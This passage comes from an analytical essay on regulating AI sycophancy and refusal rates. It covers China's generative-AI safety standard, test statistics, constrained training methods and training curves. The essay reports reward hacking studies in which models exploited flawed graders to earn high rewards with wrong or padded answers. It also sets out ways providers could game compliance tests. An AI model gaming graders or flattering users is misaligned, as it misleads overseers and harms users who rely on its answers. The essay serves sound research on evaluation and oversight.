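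The rules on data annotation come closer to covering the reward. Annotators are the people or programs that label examples for training, and their instructions can train a model to flatter as easily as a reward can. The standard requires written annotation rules that lead to authentic, accurate and objective data. At least one reviewer must approve every item labelled for safety. Assessors check the rules and the review logs. They could therefore find an instruction to prefer answers that users would enjoy, but the standard doesn't require them to look for one.

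CSET questions how well the standard's stricter measures can be enforced, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release models quickly. That doubt applies especially to duties that assessors check by reviewing documents.

### How often a bad model passes

Each of the four pass marks equals its limit, a lenient choice familiar from factory inspection, so a model exactly at a limit passes slightly more than half the time. In the test of 1,000 outputs, a model with 10% bad outputs passes 52.7% of the time, one with 11% passes 17% of the time, and one with 12% passes 2.7% of the time. A model with 9% bad outputs complies with the standard but still fails the test 12% of the time.

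The second sample, which software checks, makes passing harder. If that sample were independent of the first and the software made no mistakes, a model with 10% bad outputs would pass both checks 28% of the time. But software that misses bad outputs would pass most borderline models, so the outcome would depend mainly on the manual check.

Allowing at most 84 bad outputs in the manual check, instead of 100, would cut the chance of passing to just under 5% for a model whose true rate of bad outputs is exactly at the limit, without adding questions. Retesting is a bigger problem, because nothing in the assessment method stops a provider from drawing new questions after a failure. A model with 11% bad outputs has a 60% chance of passing the manual check at least once in five tries.

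The 5% limit on data sources is weaker still, because the standard sets no sample size for it. Suppose a provider examines 20 pages from a website where 6% of pages are bad. The provider will find at most one bad page 66% of the time, and can then keep the source.

These chances assume that the questions are drawn at random from a much larger supply. If the bank has only 2,000 questions and the model always gives the same answer to each, a sample of 1,000 covers half the bank and estimates the model's failure rate on it more precisely. A model that fails 12% of the bank would then pass only about 0.4% of the time. However, this doesn't improve the estimate of how often the answers users receive would fail.

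### What the pooled score hides

The 90% target applies to all 31 risk types together. The bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each of the 17 types covering core values and discrimination and at least 20 for each of the other 14. These minimums add up to only 1,130 questions, and whoever builds the bank can choose the remaining 870 freely.

A model could fail every question in three of the 50-question types, say terrorism, ethnic hatred and gender discrimination, and still pass the test more than 99.9% of the time if it got everything else right. It would fail only 150 of 2,000 questions, or 7.5%. If it also failed a fourth 50-question type, it would still pass about half the time. The seven types concerning other people's rights, which include privacy, defamation and danger to health, may have only 140 questions between them, so a model that failed all of those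 and got everything else right would score 93%.

In the antibiotics example, the relevant type could have as few as 20 questions. A medical assistant that affirmed every false claim in them would lose one percentage point.

Enlarging the bank can make this worse, because the minimums don't grow with it. In a bank of 10,000 questions, the 17 larger types could still have only 50 questions each, which is 850 questions in total, or 8.5% of the bank. A model that failed all 850 would pass about 97% of the time.

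The refusal tests catch some of these models, but they also use pooled scores. The bank of questions that a model should refuse needs only 500 questions, including at least 20 for each of the 17 types. A model that answered all 20 questions about terrorism and refused the other 480 would pass about 95% of the time.

The standard could set a separate pass mark for each type, but the mark would have to be fairly loose because the samples are small. A model that fails 5% of questions in every type is well within the limit, yet if it had to get at least 45 of 50 right in each of the 17 larger types, it would fail at least one type about half the time. A minimum of 40 out of 50 works better. The same model would nearly always pass, while a model that failed 40% of the questions in one type would pass about 0.2% of the time. The assessor would have to ask all 50 questions for each type, since a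 random 1,000 from the whole bank would include only about 25 from each.

### Training on the test

Section 5.1 suggests that providers build a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model and then test the model again. The appendix on assessment describes a bank of test questions for checking whether a model meets the 90% target. The standard gives the two banks slightly different names but doesn't require them to contain different questions. A provider could therefore follow section 5.1 by training on the assessment bank without breaking any rule in the appendix.

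The effect could be large. Suppose a model produces bad outputs on 20% of questions it has never seen, twice the limit. The provider then trains it on 60% of the bank until it answers those questions perfectly. Its failure rate on the whole bank falls to 8%, and it passes the manual check 99% of the time. The test can't show whether the training also improved its answers to new questions.

The standard requires providers to keep the systems on which they train models apart from those that serve users, and says they should store safety annotations separately from other data, but neither measure keeps test questions out of training. Updating the question bank monthly helps a little, but the standard doesn't specify how many questions to replace, so changing ten of 2,000 would apparently be enough.

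The standard also does not specify who writes the assessment bank. It is addressed to providers and is also meant as a reference for regulators and outside evaluators, so any of them might write the bank. In practice, companies have done much of the work. The Decoder reports that they had to compile thousands of sensitive keywords and questions themselves, and that an employee of one company described months of trial and error before passing. 9to5Mac (2025), relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes specialised agencies that coach companies for the test.

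Companies also helped write the standard. Its drafting organisations include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, as well as universities and state institutes. Companies commonly help draft technical standards because they know what is feasible, but their involvement here is a good reason to have someone else write the questions.

Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI powered censorship system* (2025) reports that a state research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, developed a safety benchmark with 400,000 Chinese prompts in early 2024. As an alternative, a regulator could draw 1,000 questions from a bank of that size for each assessment and keep the rest secret. A provider that saw every question used in ten assessments would have seen at most 2.5% of the bank.

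For sycophancy, the rule should require providers to keep a log of the prompts they train on and let the assessor compare it with the test questions. The assessor should also write new questions after training ends. If the model fails the new questions far more often than the old ones, it has probably learned the old test questions.

### When two failing models make a passing one

The two refusal limits have another weakness, which would remain even if an outsider wrote every question. Consider two models:

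- The strict model refuses 100% of the questions it should refuse, but also 8% of those it should answer.
- The lax model refuses 92% of the questions it should refuse and none of the others.

The strict model breaks the rule by refusing too many questions it should answer, and the lax model by refusing too few that it should refuse. But a service that picks one of the two at random for each question meets both limits, because it refuses 96% of the questions it should refuse and 4% of those it should answer. On the standard's 300-question tests, each model alone would pass both parts about 3% of the time, while the mixture would pass 72% of the time.

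The two refusal limits therefore break the condition on mixtures that Singh and colleagues need for their menu of licences.

Charging a fee for the test and granting a licence for passing can enforce a single limit, here 10% bad outputs. If China charged 52.7 million yuan to test 1,000 outputs, and passing was worth 100 million, a provider whose model has 9% bad outputs would pass 87.6% of the time. It could expect 87.6 million, which is more than the fee, so it would enter. A provider at 11% could expect only 17 million and would stay away. A provider at exactly 10% would break even on average.

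With two limits, no single fee deters every provider that breaks the rule without also deterring some that comply. A model with a 5% error rate on each refusal test complies, but passes both only 32% of the time. A model that wrongly answers 5.5% of the questions it should refuse, and makes no errors on the other test, breaks the rule but passes both 41% of the time. Any fee that deters the second model's provider therefore also deters the first model's.

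The theorem extends this to whole menus of licences. An evidence distribution gives the probability of each possible test result for a model. A menu that sorts every provider correctly exists if and only if the set of evidence distributions that the rule counts as non-compliant is closed and convex. Convexity is the condition on mixtures. A closed set includes its boundary, so a model exactly at the limit has to count as non-compliant.

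Convexity holds because a provider that picks between two models at random can expect a licence to earn it an amount between what it could expect from each model alone. If neither amount covers the fee, the mixture's won't either. Licences that deter providers of both the strict and the lax model therefore also deter a provider that mixes them, even though the mixture complies.

Closedness follows from a similar argument. The expected value of a licence changes smoothly with the failure rate, so if it is negative for every model above 10%, it is at most zero for a model at exactly 10%. The standard technically violates this condition because it passes a model at exactly 90% qualified, but moving the boundary slightly would fix it.

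The averaging argument applies to a licence priced on one piece of evidence. Pass rates don't average in a long test where the service chooses a model afresh for each question, as the jump from 3% to 72% shows. In such a test, a fee of 10% of the licence's value would deter providers of the strict model and of the lax model, but not providers of the mixture. The regulator's dilemma is therefore less severe in a long test than the theorem suggests, although a single pass-or-fail licence still sorts providers wrongly near the limits.

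### Evasion or compliance

Here too, whether mixing counts as evasion depends on whether the rule applies to each model or to the service on average. The standard's wording leaves this unclear, because it sets refusal rates for "the model" while companies file a service.

The case for judging the average is weaker when users can repeat questions. Suppose each model always treats a given question the same way. The lax model answers 8% of the forbidden questions, and a user who asks the same one three times has an 87.5% chance of reaching that model at least once. A persistent user can therefore get answers to nearly 8% of forbidden questions, above the 5% limit. The same problem arises with sycophancy, since a user who dislikes being corrected about antibiotics can ask again until the more flattering model replies.

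A regulator who wants to prevent this can test each model behind the service separately, or ask each question several times and count it as a failure if any answer is bad. The second method also works when the regulator can't see how many models there are.

Singh and colleagues propose two other remedies, both of which change the rule. The first would also prohibit every mixture of non-compliant models. For the refusal limits, the two error rates would then have to add up to less than 5%, so a model with 3% errors on each test, which now complies comfortably, would fail. The second would replace the separate limits with a single score that meets the condition. A 5% limit on the average of the two error rates would do so, but the strict model, with error rates of 0% and 8%, would then pass on its own.

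The pooled 90% target is already a single score of this kind. It resists mixing but can hide complete failure on one type of risk. Giving each type its own pass mark would expose that failure but make mixing possible again. The drafter has to choose which weakness to accept. For most rules, hidden failures seem worse, because a provider has to run two models to exploit mixing and an assessor can test both.

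### Experiments with licences

In the first of the paper's three small experiments, a simulated regulator prohibited three patterns of results, and a provider picked among them at random. A regulator that compared the provider's evidence with each pattern separately granted the provider a licence, but one that also considered mixtures of the patterns did not.

The second experiment used pictures of birds. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds appeared against water, so a model could learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. The regulator wanted to exclude such models. The entry fee was 15, and a licence could be worth at most 250. After 300 samples used to set up the test, the licence of a model trained to rely less on backgrounds grew to 250, while that of an ordinarily trained model never recovered the fee. But the regulator already knew what behaviour to look for, because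 it had defined the prohibited behaviour using an ordinarily trained model mixed with random guessing. A regulator testing a new assistant for sycophancy would not have a known example like this to work from.

In the third experiment, the rule limited the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions to 0.6. The regulator couldn't measure this difference from single pairs of predictions, so it used a substitute measure that tends to overstate it. Non-compliant providers couldn't expect to profit, but compliant providers with a true difference between about 0.45 and 0.6 also stayed out.

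All these results assume that providers know how good their models are and enter only if they expect a profit. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that real providers may be cautious, make mistakes or coordinate with one another. The Chinese companies that needed months of trial and error, or failed for reasons they couldn't identify, evidently did not know their chances in advance.

The standard sets no entry fee either, so the only deterrent it creates is the cost of preparing for the test. A provider whose model has 12% bad outputs passes the manual check about once in 37 attempts. If access to the Chinese market is worth more than 37 times the cost of an attempt, a rational provider would keep trying. An entry fee would discourage this, but Singh and colleagues warn that raising the cost of entry may favour large companies.

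## Training towards a target that has no gradient

Gradient descent can't use the failure rate as its loss, although that would be ideal for a provider facing the 1% limit. Suppose an assistant has to answer yes or no to 1,000 prompts such as "Antibiotics cure flu, right?", and always gives the more probable answer. Its margin on a prompt is the log probability of the flattering answer minus that of the honest one, so it fails whenever the margin is above zero. Early in training, the margins might be spread evenly from −5 to 5. A small step that shifts every margin by 0.001 would then change 0.1 answers on average, so about nine in ten such steps would leave the number of failures unchanged.

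The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere, as it is for a classifier's count of mistakes. *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018) makes the same point about counts and proportions in general. Engineers have several ways around this, each with its own drawbacks.

### Surrogates that bound the count

The oldest remedy replaces the jump with a sloping curve that never falls below the count. Two common choices, for a margin m, are the hinge and the logistic:

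count = 1 if m > 0, otherwise 0

hinge = max(0, 1 + m)

logistic = log₂(1 + e^m)

| Margin | Count | Hinge | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 4.40 |

If either surrogate averages 0.01 or less over a sample, at most 1% of the sampled answers failed. But a model that complies can still have a high surrogate. A model with a margin of −0.5 on every prompt never fails, yet its average hinge is 0.5, fifty times the limit. To reduce the average hinge to 0.01, the provider would have to push nearly every margin to −1 or below, which could make the model worse in other ways.

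A model can even have a lower surrogate value than another and fail more often. Suppose one model fails 10 of the 1,000 prompts, each with a margin of 9, and another fails 20, each with a margin of 1. If all their other margins are below −1, the average hinge is 0.10 for the first model and 0.04 for the second. Training on the hinge would favour the second model, which fails twice as often.

These formulas also need a margin, and a long written answer doesn't have one. A grader reads the finished text and returns a verdict, but the provider can't tell from the verdict how the result would change if the weights changed slightly. The provider can train another model to predict the verdict as a continuous score, or use reinforcement learning.

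### Learning from samples and scores

An assistant normally picks its words at random, according to their probabilities. The verdict on any given answer is fixed, but the probability of producing that answer changes smoothly with the weights, so the expected failure rate changes smoothly too. Let π(y) be the probability of answer y, let f(y) be its score (1 for a failure, 0 for a pass), and let ∇ stand for the gradient with respect to the weights. Then:

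E[f(y)] = Σ π(y) f(y)

∇E[f(y)] = Σ f(y) ∇π(y)

∇E[f(y)] = Σ π(y) f(y) ∇log π(y) = E[f(y) ∇log π(y)]

The second line holds because f doesn't depend on the weights, and the third because ∇log π(y) equals ∇π(y) / π(y). The result is the score-function estimator, and training methods that use it are often called REINFORCE. The model writes some answers, a grader scores them, and the provider multiplies each score by the gradient of that answer's log probability and averages the results. This calculation doesn't use the slope of f, so f can be the regulator's own pass/fail test.

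The estimate is noisy, however. If a model has a single weight w that sets the probability of flattery at p = 1 / (1 + e^−w), the true slope is p(1 − p), while a single sampled answer gives an estimate of 1 − p if it flatters and 0 if it doesn't. Reducing the random error to 10% of the slope takes about 100 answers when p is 50% and about 9,900 when p is 1%. Engineers often subtract the average score from each score, which leaves the expected gradient unchanged and usually reduces the noise, but in this example it hardly helps when p is 1%.

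Training also takes a lot of computation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) notes that PPO, a common training algorithm, runs several models at once: the model in training, a reference copy of it, the reward model and a critic that predicts future scores. Simpler REINFORCE methods need less computation. Both usually penalize the model for drifting too far from the reference copy, because training on the reward alone can make answers worse.

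The estimator also reproduces the grader's mistakes, since a bad answer that passes gets the same reward as a good one. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) trained a small language model to replace digits according to rules, using a grading program that checked only the last two digits. The prompts included a hint that was correct only in those two digits. After training, the program accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

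Moya and colleagues then used correctness labels for some of the accepted answers to adjust each update. The adjustment makes the known false passes less likely and is designed not to slow the growth in acceptance. With a quarter of the accepted answers labelled, correctness reached 95.2%. Few real tasks are this clear-cut, but a sycophancy grader that wrongly passes one style of evasive answer could create the same incentive.

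### Turning the limit into a constraint

Most providers want the most useful model that stays within the limit, not the lowest possible failure rate, which an assistant could achieve by refusing to discuss facts. A provider could add a penalty of λ × failure rate to its ordinary loss, but it wouldn't know in advance which λ gives a 1% failure rate. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) found limits easier for practitioners to specify than penalties. A limit keeps its meaning when someone adds another goal, whereas penalty weights can interact in unexpected ways.

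The method of Lagrange multipliers adjusts λ during training by alternating between two steps:

1. Change the weights a little to reduce loss + λ × (failure rate − 0.01).
2. Replace λ with λ + step size × (failure rate − 0.01), or with zero if the result is negative.

λ rises while the model fails too often and falls once it is within the limit. Only the first step needs a gradient. In the second, the provider just needs the current failure rate, which it can count.

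Many earlier methods used a surrogate in both steps. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan use one only where a gradient is necessary. In their scheme, which they call the proxy-Lagrangian, a problem with one limit has two multipliers that add up to 1:

the weights minimise λ₀ × loss + λ₁ × (surrogate − limit)

the multipliers maximise λ₁ × (true rate − limit)

Suppose the true failure rate is 0.8% and the average hinge is 3%. If the hinge also set the multiplier, the penalty would keep growing even though the model already complied. If the true count sets it instead, the penalty shrinks and training can return to making the assistant useful. The paper argues that the multiplier should follow the true count because real-world rules often set a threshold for the number of decisions, not for a smoothed version of it.

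Cotter and colleagues tested the scheme on census data, with a classifier that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The classifier had to correctly identify high earners among women, men, Black people and white people at no less than 95% of the overall rate for each group. Without this requirement, it made errors on 14.2% of new cases and identified Black high earners at 81.6% of the overall rate. Using the hinge in both steps raised that figure to 126%, well above the target, and increased the error rate to 16.3%. When the true count set the multipliers, the error rate was 14.4%, but the figures for Black people (94.9%) and women (94.1%) were just below the target.

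A surrogate can also be too weak. The longer paper by Cotter and colleagues describes a Google classifier that decides whether a search calls for a map. The limits required the new version to be at least as accurate as the old one in each of ten regions. When training used the hinge in both steps, accuracy in the worst region fell short by 1.8 percentage points on the training data, hardly better than the 1.9 points with no limits. When training used true counts, the classifier met every limit on the training data but missed one by 1.8 points on new data.

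A model may fail on new data whenever the count comes from a small sample. In another of the paper's experiments, a classifier had to find at least 95% of matching business listings in each of 16 countries, some of which had few examples. One version trained with true counts met all its limits in training, but its largest miss on test data was 9 points. Hinge training came closer to the limits but made more errors overall. A provider should therefore set the multiplier using prompts that weren't used to train the weights, and keep a separate set for the final test.

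The theoretical guarantee poses a problem for regulators because it applies to a random mixture of models. The mixture needs at most one more model than there are limits, so with a single limit the provider could be serving two models, one of them above 1%. If the law tests each model separately, the provider has to choose one model from the training run. This often worked reasonably well in the experiments, but it has no guarantee. For neural networks, the guarantee for the mixture also assumes a better optimiser than gradient descent is known to be.

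### Constraints in language model training

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) used Lagrange multipliers to train an assistant. Crowdworkers ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each answer safe or unsafe. *Safe RLHF* fitted a reward model to the helpfulness rankings and a cost model to the harmlessness rankings and safety labels, so that harmful answers tended to have costs above zero and harmless ones below. The goal was to maximise reward while keeping every answer's cost at or below zero.

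Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee something about every answer, so they constrained the average cost instead:

maximise E[reward], subject to E[cost] + d ≤ 0

The developer chooses d, and a larger d makes the constraint stricter. If d is zero and the model gives 90 answers with a cost of −1 and 10 with a cost of +5, the average cost is −0.4, so the model satisfies the constraint even though 10% of its answers are harmful.

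The average cost also determines how the multiplier is updated. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for models that handle images as well as text, estimates this average with a moving average of the cost model's output. Safe RLHF therefore lacks the main advantage of the proxy-Lagrangian, because it uses a learned score instead of the true count in both steps.

It still worked fairly well. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of answers to the researchers' evaluation prompts harmful before training and 2.45% after three rounds, and people also rated the later answers as more helpful. The researchers tried seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as a single round of this training. The starting model, Alpaca-7B, was small and had little safety training, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to a current assistant.

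A provider could combine the two approaches for sycophancy by training the weights on a learned sycophancy score and adjusting λ using the corrected failure rate. Every few hundred steps, the rule's own graders would judge 1,000 fresh answers to measure that rate. At a true rate of 1%, chance alone would move the measurement by about 0.3 percentage points, so λ would have to change slowly. The provider would also have to pay for a lot of grading.

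Later work changes other parts of the method. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists several more changes, including RAD, which constrains the distribution of costs instead of only their average, and SafeDPO, which replaces reinforcement learning with supervised training. The 2026 paper's own method does not change the model's weights, and instead balances reward against cost as the model writes each answer. This could satisfy a limit on behaviour, but a rule about training would not apply to it.

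### Returning a model only if it passes

None of these methods ensures that the finished model complies. In 2019, Philip Thomas and colleagues proposed a class of algorithms, which they called Seldonian, that build a statistical test into training. If g is the model's failure rate minus the limit, a Seldonian algorithm must satisfy:

probability(g ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

The developer chooses δ, the largest acceptable chance that the algorithm returns a model that breaks the limit. Chittepu and colleagues apply the idea to Safe RLHF in three stages:

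1. Divide the prompts into a training set and a held-out set.
2. Train a candidate model on the first set, under a deliberately pessimistic version of the cost limit.
3. Compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's average cost using the held-out set. Return the model if the bound is within the limit, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The second stage is pessimistic because training repeatedly checks the candidate against the same prompts, which makes the candidate's cost look lower than it is. Without the extra allowance, more candidates would fail the final test. In reported experiments on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights, the method produced safe models with high probability and improved helpfulness and harmlessness over previous methods.

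The paper's guarantee covers the average output of a cost model, so if the model fails to detect a kind of flattery, the test will too. But the final stage doesn't need a gradient, so a provider could replace the cost score with the graders' pass/fail verdicts and use the legal limit itself. It should then use a different confidence bound. The paper's bound, based on Student's t-test, adds a multiple of the sample's standard deviation to its average, and both are zero when the sample has no failures. After 200 answers without a failure, the bound on the failure rate would therefore be 0%, although the evidence only supports a bound of about 1.5%.

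When the algorithm returns "No Solution Found," it doesn't show what to fix, which is a problem for a company with a release date. Chittepu and colleagues leave the next decision to the developer, who might go back to the base model. The developer might also keep training until a candidate passes by luck, as can happen with unlimited retests, so a rule that relies on this method should require providers to report every attempt.

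### When failures are rare

All of this gets harder as the failure rate falls. If a model fails once in 1,000 outputs, the chance that a batch of 256 contains any failure is:

1 − 0.999²⁵⁶ ≈ 23%

In the 77% of batches that contain no failure, the score-function estimate for the failure rate is zero. The rest of the reward still changes the weights, and nothing in those batches stops it from making flattery more likely. If the failure rate is one in 10,000, only about 2.5% of batches contain a failure.

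The multiplier has the same problem. Averaging over 20 batches gives 5,120 answers and about five failures, so the estimated rate would typically be off by more than 40%. A longer average is steadier but includes answers from older versions of the model, so the penalty responds late.

The usual solution is to look for prompts that cause failures and train on more of them. Dai and colleagues note that OpenAI (in its GPT-4 report) and Anthropic both disclosed using prompts from red-teaming, the deliberate search for failures, in reinforcement learning. Dai's team did the same. By the second round, their model handled most of the existing safety prompts well, so researchers attacked it and added the kinds of prompts that made it fail.

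Oversampling messages found by red-teaming can help a great deal. Suppose all the failures come from 0.5% of messages, and the model fails on 20% of those, which gives one failure per 1,000 messages overall. If the provider fills half of each batch with such messages, a batch of 256 will contain about 26 failures instead of about one every four batches. The raw failure rate in training would then be 10%, so the provider has to give each of these failures a weight of 0.01 to recover the true rate. The main drawback is that red-teaming finds only failures someone thinks to look for.

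Albarghouthi describes a more systematic version for classifiers, called adversarial training. For each example, the developer finds the permitted alteration that gives the highest loss and trains on that. For sycophancy, a provider could write 20 versions of a user's false claim and train on the one the model agrees with most often. This makes training take more computation, and the model may become too ready to contradict people who are right.

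When failures are rare, a learned score is useful for more than its gradient, because it also distinguishes between answers that all pass. The answer "antibiotics might be worth a try" may pass the test, but a good cost model would score it as worse than a clear correction. Every batch then provides some information, even if it contains no failures.

### Whether a standard should prescribe the surrogate

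The classifier experiments support a standard that fixes the count and lets each provider choose the surrogate. A rule that required every provider to train on the hinge would have pushed the income classifier far past its target and made it less accurate, and would have barely helped the map classifier. It would also prevent providers from adopting better methods as researchers find them.

For language models, a prescribed surrogate might not have a fixed meaning. Chittepu and colleagues fit their cost model only to comparisons between pairs of answers. Adding 5 to every score leaves all the comparisons unchanged, so two providers could have equally accurate cost models and very different average costs. "Average cost below zero" would be a strict limit for one and a loose limit for the other. Dai and colleagues avoid this by using the safe and unsafe labels to fix the zero point, but their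 scale still depends on their crowdworkers and data. A failure rate of 1% is much easier to compare between providers, provided the standard defines the failure test and the population.

Letting developers choose their own surrogate loss works less well in two situations. The first is when failures are too rare to count. Verifying a limit of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 outputs without a failure, so the standard may have to regulate the training effort instead. Even then, prescribing a loss formula would achieve little, because a hinge loss computed on ordinary prompts may never cover the dangerous ones. Requiring developers to do a minimum amount of red-teaming and use the results in training would be more useful.

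The second is when the provider trains directly on the official test. Any count in a standard is a count of some grader's verdicts, so once those verdicts become the reward, the count also becomes a surrogate. In the digit task, a standard that defined success as an answer the program accepted would have certified a model that was almost always wrong. Keeping the prompts secret would not have helped, because the fault was in the program. A standard can let providers train on the official grader, but people should then check a random sample of the answers the grader passes, and their verdicts should not be used in training until the assessment is over.

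The imagined law also forbids a kind of training, so it must put some limit on the choice of surrogate. The process rule already does this by barring an approval reward with nothing to offset it, and it also requires a log of reward signals and their weights. The law could let the provider choose any other surrogate, as long as the log also records the true failure rate at regular points during training.

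## What a loss or reward curve shows and what it hides

Training curves, which plot the loss or reward against the number of training steps, are the easiest evidence for a provider to hand over. A falling loss or a rising reward shows that training improved the quantity it was optimizing. An auditor enforcing the sycophancy rule wants to know whether false affirmations became rarer, but a curve can improve while they become more common.

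### A lower loss with more failures

Suppose two versions of an assistant answer the same ten yes-or-no questions, each always giving the answer it considers more probable. The log loss on a question is −ln(p), where p is the probability the assistant assigns to the right answer.

| | Probability on the right answer | Average log loss | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0.51 on all ten | 0.67 | 0 of 10 |
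| Version B | 0.99 on nine, 0.40 on one | 0.10 | 1 of 10 |

Version B has a much lower loss because it is very confident in the right answer on nine questions, while version A barely favors the right answer on each. An auditor who relied on the loss would prefer version B, even though it is the version that fails.

This reversal depends partly on how the assistant picks its answers. If it picked at random according to the probabilities, version A would be wrong 49% of the time and version B 6.9%. But even with random picking, a model with lower loss can be wrong more often. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on each of 100 questions has a loss of 0.105 and is wrong 10% of the time. A model that gives it 0.999 on 99 questions and one in a billion on the last has twice the loss, 0.21, but is wrong only 1.1% of the time. This happens because log loss becomes very large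 when the right answer gets a tiny probability, while a failure count weights every mistake equally.

A low enough loss limits the number of failures, as the logistic surrogate does. If the assistant always gives the more probable answer, each mistake adds at least 0.69 to the total loss, so an average loss of 0.10 allows at most about 14% wrong answers. Guaranteeing a 1% failure rate this way would require a loss below 0.007. A language model's next-word loss never gets near that, because several words can reasonably follow almost any text.

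The loss also depends on the examples. In supervised fine-tuning, it falls as the model gets better at imitating the example answers. If those answers flatter the user, a falling loss means the model is learning to flatter.

### What an average leaves out

Each point on a curve is an average over a batch of examples, so a rare kind of failure barely affects it. Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 contains a dangerous medical claim, and rewards run from 0 to 1. During training, the average reward on ordinary prompts rises from 0.80 to 0.82, while the reward on the medical prompts falls from 0.9 to zero. The overall average still rises by about 0.019, because the fall on medical prompts subtracts only 0.0009. If individual rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3, chance variation in the average of a 256-answer batch is about twenty times as large as that 0.0009. The auditor needs a separate curve for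 medical prompts, computed on enough of them to distinguish a real drop from chance.

A combined reward can hide a change in the same way. Suppose a provider gives accuracy 80% of the weight and users' approval 20%, and the model scores 0.70 on accuracy and 0.90 on approval. The combined reward is 0.74. If the provider changes the weights to 50% each, the reward rises to 0.80 although the model hasn't changed. Further training might then lower accuracy to 0.66 and raise approval to 0.98, which would increase the combined reward to 0.82. An auditor who saw only the combined curve would see the reward rise twice, but not the change in weights or the drop in accuracy.

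The height of a reward curve has no fixed meaning. Many training methods compare several answers to the same prompt and make the above-average ones more likely. With these methods, adding the same amount to every score shifts the curve without changing the training, so the rewards reported by two providers are not comparable.

An auditor also cannot join the curves from different training stages into one, because each stage has its own loss or reward. Even a single update may not have a single curve. OpenAI describes testing many small changes to GPT‑4o's training independently before combining them into one model. A product can also contain several trained parts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a router trained partly on how often users prefer a response decides which model answers each question in ChatGPT. Users' approval can therefore influence which answer they get even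 if the reward used to train the models ignores it.

### Equal scores, different models

Two models can have almost the same training results and still behave differently on unfamiliar prompts. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. They trained 50 image classifiers with the same data and code, changing only the random seed, which determines chance elements such as the starting weights. On ordinary test images, the classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its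 rank on pixelated ones.

The effect was smaller on photographs of objects in varied settings, where the spread was about twice that on ordinary images. But D'Amour and colleagues found similar problems in models meant for practical use. The performance of ten models for detecting eye disease in retinal photographs varied more on images from a type of camera missing from their training data than on the standard test. Language models that differed only in their seeds resolved pronouns with 96.0% to 96.5% accuracy, yet relied on gender stereotypes about professions to very different degrees.

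Later evidence on language models is mixed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The models first became more alike, then diverged sharply. Some later slowly converged again, with larger models doing so faster, but the smaller ones never did. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) reports that grammar test results were mostly stable across three seeds, and that models tended to do worse on the less stable tests. Large models may therefore be less sensitive to the seed, at least on skills they have learned well.

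Models that behave alike before post-training may still behave differently afterwards. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites work by Lu and colleagues on branches of one pretraining run that differed only in their final data. The branches refused requests similarly after supervised fine-tuning but differently after identical post-training.

A provider therefore can't show that a retrained assistant complies by showing that its curves match those of a version that passed, so the auditor has to test the retrained model itself. The margin of error from the old test is also too narrow to apply to the retrained model, because it covers only the choice of test questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe with different seeds and found that the variation between runs was roughly twice as large as the sampling variation.

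### When the reward rises and the true score falls

In all these cases the reward could be a fair measure of what the designers want. Reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend, is harder to deal with. It is also hard to measure, because in most tasks nobody can compute the true score of every answer.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where they could compute a true score for each answer. A small language model with 4 billion weights had to explain why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. Only 124,416 combinations were possible, so a program could work out exactly which features decided each case. An explanation earned a high true score if it cited the deciding features and left out the irrelevant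 ones.

The researchers trained the model for 150 steps against several deliberately flawed graders, while the exact program scored every answer in the background. One flawed grader checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. It couldn't detect unnecessary features, so the model learned to add them. In one late example, the model cited eight features when three would have been enough. On 96 held-out cases, this grader's score reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Models trained on the true score reached 0.871 on average.

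Here are the results of six of the runs. All of them started from a true score of 0.731.

| What the grader did | Reward at the end of training | True score on held-out cases |
|---|---|---|
| Computed the exact score (first seed) | 0.932 | 0.838 |
| Computed the exact score (second seed) | 0.887 | 0.905 |
| Checked only that the cited features were enough | 1.000 | 0.667 |
| Checked only the decision, not the reasons | 1.000 | 0.714 |
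| Used a language model to identify the cited features | 1.000 | 0.865 |
| Used an outdated policy with one rule missing | 0.458 | 0.840 |

Three runs ended with a perfect reward, but only one of them produced a good model. The run with the lowest reward produced a model almost as good. Its grader gave the wrong absolute scores but usually ranked better explanations above worse ones, and this kind of training relies mostly on the ranking.

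A reward curve that is flat at its maximum can mean that the model has mastered the task or that the grader can no longer distinguish good answers from bad ones. When the grader checked only the decision, the reward reached its maximum almost at once because every answer already stated the right decision. The model then had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps.

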